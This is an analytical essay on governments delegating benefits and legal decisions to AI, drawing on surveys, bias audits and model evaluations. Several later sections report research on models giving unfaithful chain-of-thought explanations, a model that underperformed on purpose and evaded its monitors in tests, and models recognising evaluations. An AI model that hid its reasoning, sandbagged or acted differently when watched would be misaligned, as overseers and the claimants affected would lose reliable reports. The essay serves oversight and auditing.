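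Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft, but they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. These tasks are the closer comparison for officials who decide benefits claims, because that work is mostly thinking.

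The closest example of ending a delegation comes from an accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes how the firm's staff relied on software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and discovered how much they had forgotten only when the firm stopped using it. This is a single firm, but it shows why employees may be overconfident when a manager asks whether they could still do the work.

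The hypothetical office that stops hiring caseworkers may therefore lose skill as well as staff. After five years, 590 of its original 1,000 caseworkers remain. If their effectiveness fell by a fifth, roughly the drop in the detection rate in the Polish study, they would do the work of about 470. There is no evidence that a fifth is the right figure for caseworkers, but any loss makes it more expensive to take the work back. Having staff decide some cases without the machine, as suggested earlier, would preserve both skills and jobs.

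### How citizens react when told about dependence

Citizens who object strongly enough might force a government to keep those skills or to end a delegation. The survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues is the most direct test of how citizens would react. The researchers recruited people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the sample by sex, age and political affiliation. The final sample had 1,198 people, after the researchers excluded those who failed both attention checks.

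Each participant read three descriptions of an imagined government, one each on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. One described people doing the work, with delays and mistakes. Another described AI doing it faster, more cheaply and more consistently. The other three kept those advantages but added a problem: the government had become dependent on the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody understood how it made them.

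After each description, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over important decisions, each from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and decisions hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
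| AI, benefits and decisions hard to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits raised trust by half a point, but respondents felt slightly less in control. When the description also mentioned a problem, trust fell below the level for human officials and respondents felt much less in control. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of these respondents wanted the government to use less AI, depending on the problem.

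Welfare was a partial exception. The benefits of AI raised trust most there, by 0.67 points, while dependence and hard-to-challenge decisions did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount. Respondents may have been more forgiving because the human alternative described to them took four to six weeks to process a standard application. Their sense of lost control still rose sharply.

Wuttke and colleagues report that 45.4 per cent of people in the human version wanted more AI and that the same percentage felt a lack of control. The repeated figure looks like a copying error, but it may be a coincidence. The statistical models in the appendix imply that about 44 per cent wanted more AI. If the control ratings roughly follow a bell curve, their average and spread imply that about 47 per cent felt a lack of control. Both estimates are close enough to 45.4 for the published figures to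 be right. In the dependence version, the share who felt a lack of control rose to 81.6 per cent.

The same models imply that about 17 per cent of people given the human version wanted less AI, compared with about 28 per cent of those given the version with only benefits. The 28 per cent figure is the better baseline, because the human version barely mentions any AI that a government could cut, so few people would ask for less. Naming a problem still has a large effect against that baseline.

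### What the survey experiment measures

The researchers told respondents that a government had become dependent on AI. In the tax version, respondents read that the authority had laid off many auditors, that the remaining specialists could hardly check the AI, and that returning to human auditing would hardly be possible. The results therefore show how people react when they are convinced that a government depends on AI, not how often such dependence occurs.

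Respondents were also reacting to more than dependence. The same description mentioned recent errors in the tax returns of self-employed people and warned that the system might be open to manipulation. Respondents might have been nearly as upset about the errors if the authority had kept all its auditors. The version about challenging decisions also mentioned staff cuts and ended by calling the tax authority a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", a phrase unlikely to reassure respondents.

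Some citizens seem to anticipate dependence on AI even when they read only about its benefits. In a pre-test with 301 other people, Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the government could still function effectively without AI. People who had read only about the benefits agreed more strongly that it couldn't than people who had read about human officials, by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. For people who had been told about dependence, the difference was 1.57 points.

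The experiment did not test a government that depends on an independent expert body that nobody can easily understand, challenge or replace. Citizens might have disliked that almost as much. The results therefore support the claim that people dislike losing control to AI, but not that they dislike it more than losing control to technocrats.

### Whether AI takes more of the blame

Politicians may keep an unpopular system if it protects them from blame. Alesina and Tabellini predicted that politicians would tend to hand over risky tasks. Handing them to an AI system could be especially convenient if the public blames people less for relying on AI than for relying on a human expert.

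In experiments on ordinary people, Feier and colleagues found in 2021 that observers punished people less for a bad result if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. But Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that observers rewarded people less for choosing to delegate to a machine. A minister might therefore lose some approval when she introduces an AI system and recover some of it if the system fails.

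*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports survey experiments with three representative American samples on how people blame judges who follow or reject an algorithm's advice. The experiments did not show that agreeing with the algorithm protected a judge from blame, or that an algorithm's advice had a significantly different effect from advice from other sources. Ministers may fare differently, because judges don't have to win re-election on a party's record and taking advice is a weaker form of delegation than letting a system decide. But these results don't support the claim that an AI protects politicians from blame better than an expert would.

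Decision-makers may still want to use AI this way. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) let people choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it. Half could delegate only to an AI, and half only to another participant. The experimenters paid out one donation in ten.

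In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to the person. In a second, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

Hüholt and Szech argue that people delegate to escape responsibility, and that an AI makes this easier because its abilities are unclear, so people can persuade themselves that it will decide well. Part of the second study supports this. Delegation to the AI was more common when the donation was real (29.7 per cent) than when it was hypothetical (25.9 per cent), while delegation to a person was less common when the donation was real (15.9 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent). Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities a little higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63).

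The reasons people gave in the first study suggest a less cynical explanation. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. But 30 of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, while only one person said this about the human. The additional demand for AI therefore came largely from people who said they trusted its judgement. They may have been rationalising, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, but the change in ability ratings is too small to show whether they were.

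The participants weren't politicians, and the human they could delegate to instead of the AI was a stranger with no special expertise. Hüholt and Szech reply that expertise matters less when a moral dilemma has no clearly right answer. That may be true of a choice between two good charities, but a minister deciding how to ration medical treatment can consult doctors and ethicists who have studied such choices for years. If participants could have delegated to such experts, the AI might have lost its advantage.

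People who make a decision may also differ from those it affects in whether they want an AI to make it. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) on a fictional decision about layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to an AI than those deciding on behalf of others, while people whom the decision would affect preferred a human. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was relief from responsibility. If ministers and claimants differ in the same way, a government may adopt AI despite public opposition and be reluctant to give it up.

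### Rule by experts and rule by AI

Surveys show considerable support for giving experts more power. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that a median of 58 per cent of people across 24 countries thought it would be good for experts, not elected officials, to make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. Most people also supported representative democracy, so many seem to support both.

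Support for AI depends heavily on the question. A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an algorithm. In Spain 66 per cent were in favour, while in the United Kingdom 69 per cent were against. The 51 per cent is not comparable with Pew's 58, because people may have supported the idea mainly to have fewer politicians, and probably few of them had a clear idea of how an algorithm would do a legislator's job.

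In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about three ways of deciding the EU's budget: by elected institutions alone (the existing arrangement), by AI alone, and by a combination of the two. Respondents thought that the existing arrangement gave citizens the most say. They rated the procedure and results of the combination about as highly as those of the existing arrangement, but tended to regard a decision by AI alone as illegitimate.

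That pattern makes advisory systems politically safer than autonomous ones. It also gives governments a reason to have a person sign each decision, even if that person has no time to check it. Voters who object to AI deciding alone may therefore accept a system in which it effectively does.

To compare support for technocrats and AI properly, researchers would need to describe the same decision to similar people and change only whether an expert body or an AI makes it. They would also need to describe the expert body's failings as frankly as Wuttke and colleagues described the AI's. On present evidence, we can't say which kind of delegation the public would be more willing to give up.

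### When dislike becomes pressure

Public anger ended one delegation to an algorithm in August 2020. England had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator used a statistical model to adjust teachers' proposed grades. The model lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level grades, which universities use to decide whom to admit. Students protested, and four days after they received their results, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

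This case was unusually favourable to public pressure. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, knew how the model had affected them and had parents who could vote. Teachers had also already submitted their own grades, which could replace the model's. A benefits agency that has lost its caseworkers has no such fallback, however angry the public is.

People harmed by a benefits system receive their decisions separately and may not know that an algorithm was involved. In the British experiment, respondents had to spend at least 30 seconds on each description, which told them exactly what was wrong. Few claimants will receive an explanation this clear. Most of the public may notice only that refunds arrive faster, and in the experiment, people who had read only about the advantages trusted the government more.

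Respondents could also ask for less AI without giving anything up. A government that took back the work might have to raise taxes or let queues grow while it trained new staff. Some of the roughly two-thirds who wanted less AI would presumably change their minds if they had to wait six weeks for a payment. Taking back the work also gets harder as staff leave, so the public may become most worried about dependence on AI when it is hardest to end.

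Voters can't easily use an election to express a view about one system. Dutch voters put Mark Rutte's party first after the childcare benefits scandal, but they were also voting on the pandemic, the economy and much else, so they weren't necessarily approving of what the tax authority had done.

Organised groups can make up for some of this. They contributed to many of the cancellations and bans that Redden and colleagues collected, and a campaign needs far fewer people than an election. But a minister under pressure can announce that the agency has bought a better system, and that may well satisfy people who were angry about the old system's mistakes.

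## Tests of AI models as decision-makers

A minister who promises a better AI system can ask for evidence first. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of cases in a day, and they have published many such tests since 2025. The results bear on three supposed weaknesses of AI compared with human experts: it can't give its real reasons, it makes the same mistake everywhere, and it has no professional norms to keep it within the rules.

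### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text showed what actually decided a case, an official could check much more than a risk score alone allows, and an agency could more easily meet its legal duty to give reasons.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought reports what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

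In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models would acknowledge a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, and their rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was somebody's opinion about the answer, the models acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time. A caseworker who tells a model what she expects to find may therefore get back an argument for her view that does not mention her remark.

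The percentages depend heavily on the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. Claude's 25 per cent covers only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of all Claude's explanations are false.

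*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models without hints, using pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no to the first. It often answered no to the second as well, arguing that "south of" means little for places so far apart. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself like this on about 13 per cent of 4,834 pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, did so on only two. A model can therefore do badly on the hint test and still reason consistently about ordinary questions.

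An agency whose vendor supplies only the model's final answer probably loses much of the useful evidence. Young searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, though a keyword search is a crude measure.

The newest models may be harder to check this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 reported that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability" was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads Astra's chain of thought is less likely to catch misbehaviour. According to The Stack, the model card, OpenAI's technical description of Astra, calls the decrease "substantial". Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

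Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can run text through the same layers of the network repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

### The reasons people give

Human experts set a lower standard for comparison than we might expect. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the original decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but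 not the defendant's characteristics.

Psychologists have found the same thing in much less serious decisions. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed and reported the swap in only 13 per cent of trials, and in most of the others they explained a choice they had never made.

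A caseworker with a file has more information than someone choosing stockings, but so did the judges. The advantage of a human expert is that she can be questioned about her reasons and face consequences if they turn out to be false, but this doesn't guarantee that they are true.

### Running the same case again

Spamann and Klöhn could show only that groups of judges differed. Each judge decided one version of the appeal, so nobody knows which judges the defendant's characteristics influenced. But an agency can test a scoring model, or a language model with no stored memory, by changing one fact in a file and running the case again to see whether the decision changes.

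Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test they varied a sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses in which the decision had flipped. In one pair of responses, the applicant's debts were identical, but the model called them an insurmountable problem in one and said in the other that his creditworthiness outweighed them. Either explanation looks sensible alone, so an official who read every response carefully could still miss the bias.

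An effect of 3.7 percentage points is small for any one applicant, but it comes to about 3,700 decisions in every 100,000. The effect could also favour or harm different groups in another model, so an agency can't assume that a published result applies to the model it uses.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that an auditor using this method only needs to be able to send cases to the system in use, and doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. A contract can guarantee this ability, including for outside auditors. A model may answer the same text differently by chance, so the auditor should run each version several times or switch off the random variation, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did when testing how models ranked the urgency of patients' cases.

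When testing a model, it is hard to know which facts to change. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B whether a person qualified for particular US government benefits. Each question contained all the relevant facts but followed a real conversation between a chatbot and one of 1,396 people of different backgrounds. The models' answers varied with the ethnicity and gender of the person in the conversation, although the facts about eligibility stayed the same.

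The researchers measured how likely a model was to answer yes, so many of these shifts wouldn't have changed a decision. People from different groups may also have talked about different subjects in the earlier conversations. Even so, an auditor who changed only the ethnicity recorded on a form would have missed the effect. Arcuschin and Chanin's team partly solved this problem by using another model to suggest facts to vary, and found influences that earlier researchers had overlooked, such as how formally an applicant wrote.

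### How shared mistakes add up

Suppose 1,000 assessors set weekly hours of home care for similar people. Each assessor's awards are off by some amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of one hour. How far the agency's average award is likely to be off depends on the correlation between the assessors' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

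The variance of a sum includes each assessor's own variance, σ², and a contribution of ρσ² for every ordered pair of assessors. With n assessors there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. The last column of the table shows how many independent assessors would do equally well.

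| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of the average, n = 1,000 and σ = 1 | Equivalent independent assessors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average award will typically be off by about two minutes if the errors are independent, and by about 46 minutes if ρ is 0.6. In the second case, hiring another 1,000 assessors would make almost no difference. Copies of a single model with the same instructions are close to the bottom row.

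The same problem affects appeals. If an agency gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong and an equally accurate reviewer makes independent errors, only 10 of those mistakes will survive a review. If the agency's and reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 64 will survive. A second opinion therefore does little for a claimant if it comes from a model that makes the same mistakes.

Using another company's model may help less than an agency hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement rate isn't a value of ρ, but when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, their errors had a correlation of about 0.65.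 More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. He compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the correlation depends on the questions. When an unlikely event happens, almost every forecaster is wrong in the same direction. A fair test would measure individual people on the same 568 questions. The résumé figure has a similar weakness, because an odd rating by the human judge counts as an error by every model that disagrees with it.

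The most recent test is closer to public administration. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent.

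Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is a little too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent, so the vote beat most of them. But 15 equally accurate, independent voters would have reached about 98 per cent. A few questions also relied on documents the models didn't have, which would tend to make the models fail together.

Human errors are correlated too. If the correlation between caseworkers' errors were 0.2, the middle of the range that Spiro cites for human forecasters, 1,000 caseworkers would be equivalent to only five independent ones. Models may also have learned some of their mistakes from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on the same website had a pattern of bias across topics that closely resembled the models', although Spiro could compare only five topics.

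Consistency also has advantages. One system can treat like cases alike, so a claimant's income doesn't depend on which caseworker opens her file. Shared errors may be easier to find, because an auditor who discovers one can search for others with the same features, while finding mistakes that 1,000 caseworkers made for different reasons may require rereading every file. Once the agency corrects the system, the correction reaches every copy, though Robodebt's hundreds of thousands of recipients still needed someone willing to make it. A new instruction to a language model can also change answers in cases it wasn't meant to affect, so the agency should rerun all its test cases after each correction.

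### Keeping to the law and the role

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal. Precedent strongly affected the model's decision, but sympathy for the defendant did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) found the same pattern among 91 law students and the reverse among 31 federal judges. Posner and Saran tried to write instructions that would make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but did not succeed.

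In a second experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the AI models applied the rules without error. Eric Posner, a law professor there, treats this as a possible weakness too, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

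Legislatures often want benefits rules applied strictly, and nobody should receive more money because an official likes her. But some rules produce results that hardly anyone intended. Dutch officials applied an all-or-nothing rule to parents who had made small mistakes, and a model that behaved as GPT-4o did might well have applied it too. Ignoring sympathy protects claimants from favouritism, but it also removes a reason to question a bad rule.

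The appeal result seems to conflict with the loan test, in which an irrelevant sentence did influence Claude Sonnet 4. The two tests used different models and different kinds of task. In the appeal, a legal rule pointed towards an answer, whereas a loan officer has to weigh several factors. Irrelevant facts may therefore matter most where the law leaves an official some discretion. One appeal and a handful of models can't establish this, but an agency could check it by testing clear and borderline cases separately.

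A decision-maker also has to know the law to follow it. In the Colombian study, the models averaged 71 per cent on multiple-choice questions about administrative law, which tied with procedural law as their weakest area. When they had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. That score depends partly on how an answer compares with the expert's in content and length, so it isn't the share of answers that were correct. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and some of the others didn't exist.

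Manrique and colleagues tested the models without internet access, whereas a public agency would normally let a system search the current law. Search should help, but it doesn't prevent all errors. The researchers cite earlier work in which commercial American legal tools with access to a database answered between 17 and 33 per cent of questions incorrectly. A lawyer who invents a statute risks her career, but that risk doesn't deter a model, so the agency has to check citations in some other way. Ordinary software can at least confirm that a cited article exists.

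An AI agent must stay within its instructions as well as the law. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is progress, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and coding has little in common with deciding claims.

### Behaviour under inspection

Unlike a scoring model, a language model might behave better during an inspection, because it can often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular pattern. Given a test question and a request typical of real use, the probe would pick out the test question more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

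*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use was clearer in larger ones. Research summarised in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the purpose of a test of its alignment.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. The probes may also partly be detecting differences in wording between exam questions and ordinary requests. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing, but only in tests that pushed it to evade them. Those tests don't establish how often it would do so without being pushed.

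Officials also know when someone is inspecting them, and their motives for behaving differently are easier to understand. An official who knows which files an auditor will read can take more care over them. In the Robodebt case, officials went further and gave the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of legal advice.

An auditor can check both people and models by choosing real decisions at random after they have taken effect, when it is too late to prepare for the inspection. An agency can also test a model on past claims in their usual format, which gives fewer clues that it is a test than a typical laboratory question does. This is harder with an AI agent that can make payments or write to claimants, because the agency has to connect it to imitation databases, which may be noticeably fake.

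### From the laboratory to a public agency

All of these experiments took place outside a working public agency. An agency uses a model together with its own instructions, a source of current law, links to government registers and some form of human review. Any of these can correct a fault in the model or introduce a new one. Posner similarly points out that judges work within a hierarchy and under social and political pressures, which an experiment with one model leaves out.

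The exact percentages therefore don't carry over well. Many of the models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra, and a current model might do much better on the same questions. But newer models won't necessarily be better in every respect. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, and OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor.

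The methods carry over better. An agency can alter cases and rerun them on its own system, measure whether a second vendor's model makes the same mistakes, and audit decisions that have already taken effect. It should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or its own staff change the instructions, since results for one version may not hold for the next.

The agency could not learn from any of this whether the system does better than its caseworkers. To find out, it could run the system alongside them on new claims for several months, with only the caseworkers' decisions taking effect. Experienced reviewers would examine a random sample of the decisions without knowing whether a caseworker or the system had made each one. The agency can run this trial only while it still has caseworkers deciding claims.
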